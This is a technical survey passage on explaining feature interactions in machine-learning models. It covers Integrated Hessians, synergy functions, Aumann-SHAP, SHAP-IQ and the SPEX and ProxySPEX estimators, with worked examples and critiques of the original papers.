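Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, point out a flaw in this procedure. The γ in the formula comes from the actual sentence, so the score still depends on the surrounding words. They measure the surplus of two phrases as the score of the combination minus the scores of its parts, and this difference has a clear meaning only if each part's score is independent of the other part. They propose two ways to reduce the dependence:

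- Sampling and contextual decomposition keeps the split into β and γ, but averages σ(β + γ) − σ(γ) over many versions of the sentence in which a language model has replaced the neighboring words.
- Sampling and occlusion (SOC) doesn't look inside the network. It replaces the neighboring words in the same way, measures how much the output changes when padding tokens take the place of the phrase, and averages the changes. In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues replaced ten words and drew 20 samples.

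Both methods can score every phrase in a sentence's grammatical tree, so a reader can infer the surplus of "not interesting" by comparing its score with those of "not" and "interesting". Unlike Archipelago, neither method can score words that are far apart as one group.

Jin and colleagues also tried padding the neighboring words instead of sampling them, and the scores matched human sentiment labels and other reference scores much less closely. This suggests that blank surroundings are not neutral for a trained model, which is evidence against ArchAttribute's choice of context. But ArchAttribute agreed with human phrase labels somewhat better than SOC did in Tsang and colleagues' comparison, so the evidence is mixed.

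Model-Agnostic Hierarchical Explanations (MAHE), from *Can I trust you more?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), extends LIME's approach of fitting a simple model to altered inputs. MAHE first fits a model with one term per feature and freezes it. It then trains a small neural network on the same altered inputs and detects interactions from that network's weights. For each detected group, it fits another small network to the error left by the first model. The explanation adds one group at a time and can report how much the fit improves.

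Because the group terms fit only what is left over, a MAHE score behaves more like a surplus than a joint effect. If all four combinations of "not" and "bad" counted equally and the networks fitted perfectly, the pair would score +0.35, a quarter of its surplus of 1.4. "Bad" and "awful" would score +0.15, the same confusing sign as before. MAHE also allows groups to overlap, and then the scores are not unique, because adding any function of x₂ to the term for {x₁, x₂} and subtracting it from the term for {x₂, x₃} leaves the fit unchanged. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu avoid this problem by requiring disjoint groups.

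### Substitution or switching off

Even someone who wants the surplus may need a joint effect to interpret it. In the earlier example from Oh, a surplus of −0.25 means that the features substitute for each other in the OR function, but that one switches the other off in the AND function. To separate the two cases, Oh measures three effects for each feature, using inputs from the data as the baseline: the effect of the feature alone, its effect when the other features are present, and the joint effect of all the other features without it. For the first feature, these are:

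| Function | Feature alone | Feature with the others present | Other features without it | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both inputs on | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| AND, only the first input on | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The other features weaken the first feature's effect in both rows. Oh calls a weakened feature redundant if the other features alone move the output in the same direction as it does, by at least half the size of the surplus. Otherwise the feature is "gated", which means the others suppress its effect without replacing it. The OR function meets the condition for redundancy, but the AND function does not.

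The rule also works for features that lower the output. "Awful" lowers the rating by 0.8 alone but by only 0.2 after "bad", so the surplus is +0.6. "Bad" alone lowers the rating by 0.8, which is more than half of 0.6, so "awful" is redundant even though the surplus is positive. The sign of a surplus identifies redundancy only if one also knows whether the features raise or lower the output.

Oh tested the rule on models trained on constructed functions. The rule correctly identified 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated ones, whereas the feature's own score and the pair's interaction value never distinguished the two types of case. The same kind of rule worked about as well with k-SII scores, using the total score of the other features in place of their joint effect.

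Because Oh treats all the other features as one block, readers can't tell from the label "redundant" which feature is the substitute. When one feature nearly duplicated another in the data, boosted trees relied mainly on one copy, and the method labelled the other copy inactive rather than redundant in 72% of cases. Oh tested only tabular data and did not run a user study, so it is unclear whether such labels would confuse readers less than a signed score does.

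## How are interactions attributed in networks with continuous inputs?

The six interaction indices use only the model's outputs on inputs where each feature is either fully present or at its baseline. But a pixel's brightness, a blood-pressure reading, or a number in a word's embedding can also take any value in between. In a neural network, an analyst can therefore add up the gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, as Integrated Gradients does for single features.

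### Applying Integrated Gradients twice

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) extends Integrated Gradients to pairs of features. A feature's Integrated Gradients score is a function of the input x, so one can differentiate and explain it too. Applying Integrated Gradients to the score of feature i shows how much feature j contributed to that score. The method is called Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives.

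The score φᵢ is xᵢ − xᵢ′ times the average slope of f in xᵢ at the points x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. For a different feature j, the slope of this score in xⱼ is

∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂²f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα,

where the factor α comes from the chain rule. Integrated Gradients now averages this slope over the points x′ + β(x − x′) and multiplies the average by xⱼ − xⱼ′. At such a point, feature i has moved only a fraction β of the way from its baseline, which adds a factor β in front and changes α to αβ inside f:

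Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

When j = i, the variable xᵢ appears both in front of the integral and inside it, so the product rule adds a first-order term:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα dβ + (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ² dα dβ.

The journal version has a misprint in the last integral, where it shows the mixed derivative. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the correct formula.

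The result is an n-by-n table with a self-term for each feature on the diagonal and two equal mixed entries for each pair. Janizek and colleagues show that it satisfies seven axioms:

- Interaction completeness: all entries add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Self-completeness: if a feature interacts with no other feature, its self-term equals its Integrated Gradients score.
- Interaction sensitivity: if only features i and j differ from the baseline and the output changes, their self-terms and mixed entries account for the whole change, and all other entries are zero.
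- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Interaction linearity: the scores of a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry preservation: two interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines interact in the same way with every other feature.
- Interaction symmetry: Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ.

The entries in each feature's row of the table also add up to that feature's Integrated Gradients score. Janizek and colleagues therefore interpret the self-term as the feature's main effect, the part of its score left after subtracting its interactions with other features.

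### The product of two features

That interpretation fails for f = x₁·x₂ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The Integrated Gradients score of each feature is x₁·x₂/2. Applying the method again splits each score equally between the two features, so all four entries are 1/4.

| Part of the explanation | Integrated Hessians | Shapley-Taylor at order two |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 1/4 | 0 |
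| x₂ alone | 1/4 | 0 |
| The pair | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1 |

Half of the total goes to self-terms, although neither feature has any effect without the other. k-SII and Faith-Shap give the same result as Shapley-Taylor here. Recursive Shapley also assigns half of a pure two-feature interaction to self-terms, so continuous inputs are not the cause of this split.

The opposite error also occurs. The model 2·x₁·x₂ − x₁/2 − x₂/2 looks like a pure interaction in the table because both self-terms are zero, yet each feature alone lowers the output by 1/2.

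The seven axioms do not require these results. If we double every mixed entry and adjust the self-terms to keep the row totals unchanged, the new table also satisfies all seven and gives all of x₁·x₂ to the pair. But no symmetric table whose rows add up to the Integrated Gradients scores can give every pure interaction entirely to the pair. For x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1), those scores are 2/3 and 1/3. If both self-terms were zero, each row would contain only the shared mixed entry, so the row totals would have to be equal.

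### What the straight line misses

In the double integral, f depends on α and β only through their product u, so the mixed entry simplifies to

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) · ∫₀¹ u · ln(1/u) · ∂²f(x′ + u(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ du.

Integrated Hessians uses the second derivative only along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and weights it most heavily about 37% of the way along. For two features, the pair's Möbius coefficient is the integral of the same derivative over the rectangle with the baseline and input at opposite corners. Either score can be larger than the other.

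- For sin(x₁ + x₂) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (π, π), the Möbius coefficient is zero. Integrated Hessians gives −0.35 to each mixed entry and +0.35 to each self-term, so it detects the interaction.
- For (x₁ − x₂)⁴ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the Möbius coefficient is −2. The function is flat along the line x₁ = x₂, so every entry in the Integrated Hessians table is zero.

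Janizek and colleagues illustrate their method with a network for the XOR function, whose output is large when exactly one of two features is on. Integrated Gradients gives both features zero when both are on, as it does when both are off. With both on, Integrated Hessians gives self-terms of 5.48 and mixed entries of −5.48. The Hessian at the input would not reveal the interaction, because the network's output is flat there. The Integrated Hessians result depends on how the network behaves between the four on/off inputs. The function (x₁ − x₂)⁴ has the same outputs as XOR on those inputs, but Integrated Hessians doesn't detect its interaction.

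Janizek and colleagues also trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how pairs of drugs affect leukemia patients' cancer cells. Integrated Gradients ranked the presence of the drug Venetoclax as the most important feature, but its score varied between samples. Integrated Hessians traced part of this variation to a strong negative interaction with Artemisinin, and external data confirmed this interaction. It tended to be more negative in patients with higher activity in a set of cancer genes.

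### Networks with ReLU units

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero within each piece and do not exist at the kinks between pieces. Numerical integration almost never evaluates a point exactly on a kink, so every mixed entry comes out as zero, however strongly the features interact.

With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the pair's Möbius coefficient is 1. The formulas give zero for the mixed entries and about 0.15 for each self-term. The entries sum to 0.31 instead of 1, so the method misses the interaction and violates completeness.

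Janizek and colleagues replace every ReLU in the trained network with a smooth function called SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/b) · log(1 + e^(bz)).

In their paper, the exponent has a minus sign, which would make the function decrease. SoftPlus approaches ReLU as b grows, and the network needs no retraining. In the example, as b grows, each mixed entry approaches 0.17 and each self-term 0.33, so the table again adds up to 1. Only about 35% of the effect is attributed to the pair, although the effect is purely an interaction.

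The replacement trades off accuracy against computation. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of points needed for a given error. The bound grows in proportion to the number of features and to b², so doubling b can require up to four times as many points. In their experience, fewer than 300 points are usually enough, and about 50 are often enough.

A smaller b needs fewer points, but the explanation describes a different function. With b = 10, the example's output with one feature present rises from 0 to 0.07, and the pair's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.86. This is an unfavorable case because the one-feature inputs lie exactly on the kink. Janizek and colleagues cite a proof by Dombrowski and colleagues that switching to SoftPlus barely changes a network's outputs or single-feature attributions. As they describe it, the proof does not cover interaction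 scores, which depend on the curvature that SoftPlus adds.

### Synergy functions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe on/off methods and gradient methods in the same terms. They fix the baseline and calculate the Möbius coefficient of a set S at every input x, which makes the coefficient a function of x. They call this the synergy function of S. Their example is

f = a + b·x₁² + c·sin(x₂) + d·x₁·x₂²

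with a baseline of zero. The constant a belongs to the empty set, b·x₁² to x₁, c·sin(x₂) to x₂ and d·x₁·x₂² to the pair.

For a given baseline, any function of continuous inputs provably splits into pure interactions in exactly one way, even if the function is not differentiable or continuous. The split depends on the baseline, as it does with on/off inputs.

As with the on/off indices, a linear method is then a rule for dividing pure interactions among sets of features. Integrated Gradients divides a product such as x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ between the features in proportion to their powers, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find more equitable than the Shapley value's equal shares.

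For gradient methods, the analysis covers analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series. An added continuity axiom requires the scores to approach those of the full function as more terms of the series are included. A linear method that satisfies this axiom is completely determined by how it divides products of powers of the inputs. ReLU networks are not analytic, so the result covers them only through smooth approximations such as SoftPlus.

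Suppose a product contains xᵢ to the power mᵢ, and all its powers add up to M. Integrated Hessians gives the share mᵢ²/M² to feature i and 2·mᵢ·mⱼ/M² to the pair {i, j}. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, it gives 98% to x₁ as a main effect and only 2% to the pair, although x₁ has no effect when x₂ is at its baseline. For x₁·x₂, the pair gets 50%. Interactions of equal size can therefore get very different pair scores, so the method can also misrank pairs.

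Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose two alternatives. Augmented Integrated Hessians gives every pure interaction of one or two features entirely to its own set, and divides only larger interactions by the formula above. Sum of Powers treats the small interactions in the same way but divides a larger one only among its pairs, with larger shares for pairs whose members have higher powers. At order two, with every variable equal to 1, the methods compare as follows:

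| Method | x₁²·x₂: single features | x₁²·x₂: pair | x₁²·x₂·x₃: single features | x₁²·x₂·x₃: pairs {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Integrated Hessians | 4/9, 1/9 | 4/9 | 1/4, 1/16, 1/16 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 0, 0 | 1 | 1/4, 1/16, 1/16 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 |
| Sum of Powers | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3/8, 3/8, 1/4 |

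The augmented version corrects the error for products of two features, but to isolate an interaction, it needs second derivatives along a separate line for each pair, with all other features at the baseline. The original method uses one line for all pairs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best and recommend choosing one to suit the purpose.

### Attributing more than twice

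Butler and colleagues treat attribution as an operation Aᵢ that turns one function into another. Applying it once gives a single-feature score, and applying it twice gives AᵢAⱼf, the Integrated Hessians entry. A third application gives a score for every triple of indices. Summing the scores over one index gives the scores of the next lower order. They also draw a second-order explanation as a network, with features as nodes and nonzero mixed entries as links.

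Third-order scores reduce the error in the product example but don't remove it. For x₁·x₂, each of the eight scores is 1/8, and the two that involve only one feature add up to 1/4, compared with 1/2 at second order. For a pure three-way product such as x₁·x₂·x₃, each of the 27 scores is 1/27. Only six of them involve all three features, so the triple receives 22% of the interaction.

Third-order scores are also hard to interpret. The pair {1, 2} has separate scores for the index triples 112 and 122, and Butler and colleagues concede that the difference between them is not intuitive. They suggest combining such scores when drawing the explanation.

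### Dividing an interaction by how it develops

Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, keep the Möbius coefficients and change how each one is shared among its members. Their method explains the difference between two inputs, such as a refused loan application and a changed version that succeeds. For each set of changed features, it works as follows:

1. Divide each feature's change into m equal steps.
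2. Calculate the set's synergy at every combination of steps.
3. Treat each step as a player and calculate its Shapley value.
4. Add up the values of the steps that belong to the same feature.

With m = 1, this is the usual equal division. For x₁·x₂² from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the share of x₁ is 1/2 with one step and 0.42 with two. As m grows, it approaches 1/3, the Integrated Gradients share.

For smooth models, a feature's total over all sets also approaches its Integrated Gradients score. The method therefore splits that score into the part from the feature alone and the part from each interaction. For x₁·x₂, it assigns no main effects and gives each feature a share of 1/2 in the pair's interaction, which avoids the misleading self-terms of Integrated Hessians.

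In a credit example, having a checking account and a clean credit history had a joint coefficient of 0.132. Equal division gives 0.066 to each, while Aumann-SHAP with five steps gives 0.114 to the account and 0.018 to the history. Belahcen and Mussard describe both changes as switches between two states, so it's unclear what a partial step means. For categorical features, they recommend mixing the outputs at the two end states. Doing this for both features would give them equal shares, so the uneven result must depend on how the model responds to fractional values of at least one of them. Equal division and Aumann-SHAP ranked the features differently in 17 of 138 successful loan changes.

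Belahcen and Mussard also claim that equal division makes a "sign error" in a heart-disease model, where it assigns cholesterol +0.0034 and Aumann-SHAP assigns it −0.0044. This is weak evidence because it comes from one pair of patients, with an interaction of only 0.0103, and from a tree-based model, to which the smooth limit does not apply. The two methods divide the same coefficient by different rules, so neither sign is an error by itself.

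### Reading interactions from the weights

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) introduces Neural Interaction Detection, which uses a feedforward network's weights rather than derivatives or altered inputs. It assumes that features can interact only if they meet at a common hidden unit. To score a pair of features, it takes the smaller of their two absolute weights into each first-layer unit, multiplies it by the strength of that unit's connections to the output, and adds up the results over all units.

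These strengths are useful for choosing which groups to examine, but they are not attributions for an individual prediction. The weights are the same for every input, so a pair gets the same strength in every prediction. The strengths also have no sign and do not add up to any output.

Neural Interaction Detection can assign different interaction strengths to two networks that compute the same function. For example, x₁ + x₂ equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), where both features enter the same units. It also equals ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), where each unit receives only one feature. The method would report an interaction only for the first network, although the function is additive. Janizek and colleagues point out more generally that the method violates implementation invariance. They add that it does not apply to networks with convolutions, recurrent units or self-attention,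 which rules out transformers.

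## How can interaction scores be computed without trying every subset?

Exact interaction scores generally require the model's output for every subset of features, which means 32,768 outputs for a 15-word sentence and about 10³⁰ for a 100-word paragraph. Integrated Hessians avoids evaluating every subset, but it needs access to the network's gradients. Other methods run the model on a limited number of masked inputs and estimate the scores from the outputs. They differ in which masks they use and what they assume about the outputs for the remaining subsets.

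### Sampling random orders

The random-order definitions of Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley interaction index average discrete derivatives over all orderings, so both scores can be estimated by averaging over a sample of orderings. For Shapley-Taylor at order two, one ordering of 15 words gives a sample for all 105 pairs and needs only 121 model runs, because the pairs share many of their subsets.

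The Shapley interaction index requires the members of a pair to arrive together, so an order provides samples only for the pairs that are adjacent in it. An order of 15 words has 14 such pairs and needs 30 model runs, or about 2.1 runs per sample, compared with 1.2 for Shapley-Taylor. A pair's score must be averaged over only the orders in which the pair is adjacent. The formula that Fumagalli and colleagues print for this estimator averages over all orders and counts the non-adjacent ones as zero, which would give "over" and "moon" a score of 1/3 instead of 1/2.

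### Fitting the scores by regression

Because Faith-Shap is defined as a best fit, Tsai and colleagues estimate it by drawing subsets with probabilities proportional to the Shapley weights, running the model on them, and fitting the scores to the outputs. Each model run helps estimate many scores. They also penalize the sum of the scores' absolute values, which pushes small scores to zero and makes the fit possible with fewer outputs.

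The table shows how many model runs it took to estimate three indices closely enough that the mean squared error of the pair scores fell below 0.001, averaged over 50 inputs and 20 random seeds. The tests used film reviews of 15 words, scored by the language model BERT, and bank-marketing records with 17 features, scored by boosted trees. The true scores came from running each model on every subset.

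| Index and estimator | Film reviews | Bank records |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap, regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor, random orders | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction, random orders | 3,960 | 10,422 |

The 887 runs are under 3% of the 32,768 needed for an exact calculation. An error of 0.001 means that the score for each pair is typically off by about 0.03, when the model's outputs are probabilities.

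However, the rows differ in both the index and the estimator, so the table can't show that regression beats random orders for any one index. An index with smaller pair scores also reaches a fixed error more easily. Only Faith-Shap's estimator used the penalty, which helps if most pairs barely interact. The test also leaves out single-feature scores, which Shapley-Taylor computes exactly in 16 runs on a 15-word review.

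Regression becomes difficult when there are many scores to fit. With 100 features, there are 5,050 scores up to order two, 166,750 up to order three and more than 79 million up to order five.

### One estimator for many indices

SHAP-IQ, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, works for any index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy. It relies on the fact that each output v(T) appears in exactly one discrete derivative of a set S, the one whose context consists of the members of T outside S. Its sign there is positive if an even number of the members of S are missing from T, and negative otherwise. An index with weights m_s(t) can therefore be written as

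I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ N of (−1)^(s−k) · m_s(t − k) · [v(T) − v(∅)],

where k is the number of features that S and T share. SHAP-IQ draws subsets T at random, divides each term by the probability of drawing that subset, and averages the results. If the budget allows, it also runs the model on all of the smallest and largest subsets and samples only the rest.

The bracketed term doesn't depend on S, so one model run updates the score of every set. The same outputs can be used for every index, since only the weights change. An analyst can also estimate only a few chosen scores, which regression doesn't allow.

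Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased and converge to the true scores. After K samples, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(K·ε²), where σ² is the variance of a single sampled term. The estimates for Shapley-Taylor and k-SII always add up to the right total, but those for Faith-Shap do not.

However, σ² can be large. A discrete derivative is often a small difference between large outputs, and SHAP-IQ samples those outputs separately, so they cancel only on average. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) bounds this variance for the Shapley interaction index when all subset sizes are equally likely. With n features and m samples, the bound grows in proportion to log(n)/m for single features, n/m for pairs and n²/m for triples. With 100 features, triples may therefore need about 100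 times as many runs as pairs for the same accuracy.

KernelSHAP-IQ, published in 2024 by the SHAP-IQ group, estimates the Shapley interaction index by weighted regression. Thies and colleagues say it is accurate but needs an impractical number of samples when there are many higher-order terms to fit. SVARM-IQ, also from 2024, divides the subsets into strata and estimates an average for each stratum.

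The shapiq package collects these estimators, so an analyst can apply several to the same value function. Muschalik and colleagues also included benchmark games, which are value functions from machine-learning tasks whose outputs were calculated in advance. With these games, researchers can compare estimates with exact scores without running the original models. This kind of test works only for short inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that the benchmark's data sets have no more than 20 features.

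### Exact scores for decision trees

For decision trees, exact scores don't require every subset. If the input and a fixed baseline go the same way at a split, the feature has no effect there. If they go different ways, the path depends on whether the feature is present. Each leaf thus requires some features R to be present and others L to be absent. The tree's output is a sum over its leaves, and each leaf is a short combination of switches:

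[R present, L absent] = Σ over A ⊆ L of (−1)^|A| · v_(R ∪ A).

A tree for "not bad" has one leaf for each combination of the two words. The leaf for "bad" without "not" has the value −0.8, so it adds −0.8 to the coefficient of "bad" and 0.8 to the pair's coefficient. The leaf for "not" without "bad" adds −0.2 to the coefficient of "not" and 0.2 to the pair's, and the leaf for both words adds 0.4 to the pair's. The pair's coefficient is then 1.4, as before.

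Each index divides a switch by a known rule, so the leaves determine the scores of every index. Thies and colleagues derive a formula for a leaf's contribution that depends only on how many features the leaf requires to be present or absent, how many features are in the scored set, and how many of the set's features must be absent. Scoring one set takes one pass through the tree, and an ensemble's scores are the sums of its trees' scores. Sets whose features never appear on the same path score zero. In a tree of depth five, each path involves at most ten pairs, however many features the data has.

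Language models don't have this structure, so an estimator for long texts must rely on some other regularity. SPEX assumes that only a few interactions are large, but it defines interactions by Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients.

### Fourier and Möbius coefficients

The Möbius coefficients build v out of switches, which are AND functions. The Fourier transform instead uses parity functions, which are also called XOR functions. The parity function of a set T is +1 when an even number of its members are present and −1 when an odd number are. Any value function is a weighted sum of these functions:

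v(S) = Σ over T ⊆ N of (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T), with F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ over S ⊆ N of (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(S).

For "not bad", the two kinds of coefficient are quite different:

| Set | Output v | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient | Banzhaf interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | not scored |
| not | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| bad | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| not, bad | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 1.4 |

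A Fourier coefficient is a rescaled Banzhaf interaction score, not what a set adds beyond its subsets. Kang and colleagues give the conversions:

Banzhaf interaction index of S = (−2)^s · F(S),

a(S) = (−2)^s · Σ over T ⊇ S of F(T).

The conversion table in the later *ProxySPEX* paper gives the Banzhaf interaction index of a set S of any size as −2·F(S), which is correct only for single features. For the pair "not bad", this formula would give −0.7 instead of +1.4.

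The function x₁·x₂ has only one nonzero Möbius coefficient, which is 1 for the pair. Its Fourier coefficients are 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for each feature and 1/4 for the pair. Someone who interpreted these as separate effects would wrongly conclude that each feature matters on its own. An AND of r features has 2^r Fourier coefficients, each 1/2^r in size, so ten features produce 1,024 very small ones. By contrast, a parity function of ten features has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient but a nonzero Möbius coefficient for every subset of the ten.

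Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier transform because it limits noise. Suppose every output contains an independent random error of the same size. A Möbius coefficient for ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so its error is typically 32 times as large as that of one output. A Fourier coefficient averages all the outputs, so its error is smaller than that of one output. Kang and colleagues blame amplified noise for the failure in practice of an earlier algorithm that searched for Möbius coefficients directly.

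Converting to Möbius coefficients at the end brings back part of the problem, because missing one Fourier coefficient can make several Möbius coefficients wrong. In x₁·x₂, the Möbius coefficient of x₁ is zero only because its Fourier coefficient and the pair's cancel in the conversion. If an algorithm misses the pair, x₁ gets a coefficient of 0.5 instead.

### Evidence that few interactions matter

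Kang and colleagues ran SPEX on film reviews rated by DistilBERT, a small language model. SPEX found an average of 370 Fourier coefficients for reviews of 8 to 15 words, but only 82 for reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words. It may not have found all the large coefficients. For the longest reviews, those it found left 29% of the variance in the model's outputs unexplained, so some of the apparent sparsity may come from interactions that SPEX missed.

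Three papers from 2026 report sparse interactions in larger language models. For example, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) finds that a few interactions are large and the vast majority are close to zero.

The same pattern appears in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), which covers models such as Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 with 20 prompts for each combination of model and data set. That paper also lists conditions under which sparsity should emerge, including that the model does not rely on extremely large interactions and that its average output does not fall too sharply as more of the input is hidden. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3% or 5% of interactions are enough to reproduce a model's outputs on all masked inputs with very little error.

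For a twenty-word input, 3% of all subsets is still more than 31,000 sets, so these results do not by themselves make long inputs tractable. Whether a model is sparse depends on the functions used to describe it. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* also counts AND-OR interactions, which allow OR functions as well as ANDs. An OR of ten features is a single term in that description but has 1,023 nonzero Möbius coefficients.

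### SPEX

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, looks for the large Fourier coefficients without listing the candidates. With the settings that Kang and colleagues use, it works as follows:

1. Give every feature a random code of eight bits.
2. Build one mask for each of the 256 possible eight-bit patterns. A feature is present in a mask if its code and the pattern have an odd number of ones in common.
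3. Run the model on the 256 masks and apply a small Fourier transform to the outputs. This sorts all the Fourier coefficients into 256 bins, and each bin contains the sum of its coefficients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with certain groups of features flipped, so that present features become absent and absent ones become present.
5. Use the changes of sign in each bin to work out which set of features its main coefficient belongs to.
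6. Do all of this for three independent choices of codes, and combine the results.

A coefficient's bin depends on the codes of the features in its set. When two sets share a bin, the outputs give only the sum of their coefficients. If there are 100 large coefficients, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its bin for a given choice of codes, and about a 97% chance for at least one of the three choices.

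SPEX identifies the features in a set T by flipping groups of features. Flipping a group reverses the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of the group's features, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For the pair "not bad", flipping "not" alone would reverse the sign, but flipping both words would not. Testing every feature separately would take 100 flips for 100 features. SPEX needs only 40 because it takes its groups from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code from digital communications. Each set of up to five features produces a different pattern of signs, and a fast decoding algorithm recovers the set from the pattern.

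Small coefficients in the same bin can make some of the signs wrong. Basic decoding is guaranteed to succeed if the number of wrong signs plus the number of features in the set is at most five. The guarantee therefore covers a pair with up to three wrong signs, but covers a set of five only if every sign is correct. SPEX also uses a more flexible decoder that treats signs as less reliable when the measured values are close to zero.

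Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts it from the corresponding bin for each of the three choices of codes. This can leave another coefficient alone in its bin, so the decoding continues until it finds nothing new. The coefficients it has found form a surrogate, a simple function that approximates the model:

v̂(S) = Σ over the sets T found of (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F̂(T).

Applying the conversion formulas to the surrogate gives the Möbius coefficients and the scores of the various indices. For example, to compute Faith-Banzhaf scores at order k, one drops the Fourier coefficients of all sets larger than k and converts the rest to Möbius coefficients.

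Kang and colleagues give the approximate number of masks as C · 2^b · t · log₂(n), where C = 3 is the number of code choices, b = 8 is the code length and t = 5 is the error-correcting capacity. For 100 features this is

3 · 256 · 5 · 6.64 ≈ 25,500.

The SPEX paper lists 31,488 masks for inputs of this length. This is 3 · 256 · 41, where the 41 counts 40 flipped versions and one unflipped version for each choice of codes. By comparison, 100 features have 75,287,520 subsets of exactly five. The number of masks grows slowly with length, reaching 43,008 for 1,000 features. SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, so the model can process them in parallel.

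Shortening the codes from eight bits to four reduces the number of masks needed for 100 features to 1,968, but it leaves just 16 bins, so many more coefficients collide. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the model isn't sparse, and that it may need too many runs when each one is slow or expensive. They say that when there are few features, one can feasibly list all the Fourier terms up to a chosen size and fit them by penalized regression.

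### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs by adding a second assumption, that large interactions usually come with large interactions among their subsets. (This is a different Butler from the one who wrote about attributing more than twice.) Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks, in which each feature is present with probability 1/2.
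2. Train boosted decision trees to predict the model's output from the mask.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, and keep the largest ones.
4. If it improves the predictions in cross-validation, fit the sizes of the remaining coefficients again by regression.

The third step works from the leaves towards the root and needs no further model runs. At a split on feature i, let F₀ be the coefficients of the branch where i is absent, and F₁ those of the branch where i is present. The combined tree has the coefficient (F₀ + F₁)/2 for each set without i, and (F₀ − F₁)/2 for the same set with i added.

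In a tree that splits first on "bad" and then on "not", the branch without "bad" has outputs 0 and −0.2, so the coefficient of "not" there is 0.1. The branch with "bad" has outputs −0.8 and +0.4, so the coefficient there is −0.6. For the whole tree, the coefficient of "not" is the average of these two, (0.1 − 0.6)/2 = −0.25, and the coefficient of the pair is half their difference, (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35, as in the table above.

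For n features, Butler and colleagues used 2 to 8 times n · log₂(n) masks with ProxySPEX. For 100 features, this is about 1,300 to 5,300 masks, compared with 31,488 for SPEX. They report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. Fitting the trees takes extra time, so the overall speedup was smaller, about threefold on a sentiment task and fivefold on an image-captioning task.

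Using fewer masks matters most when each run is slow. In one application, the features were 96 attention heads, which are components of a language model. Butler and colleagues switched these heads on and off and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. Each run took 1.7 seconds, so 5,000 masks took about two and a half hours. The 31,488 masks that SPEX requires would have taken about 15 hours.

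### How strong is the evidence for a hierarchy?

To test their second assumption, Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, and ran SPEX until its surrogate explained more than 90% of the variance. For each feature set with one of the largest Fourier coefficients, they calculated the share of its direct subsets (those with one feature removed) whose coefficients were also among the largest. This share averaged above 80% for every cutoff they tried.

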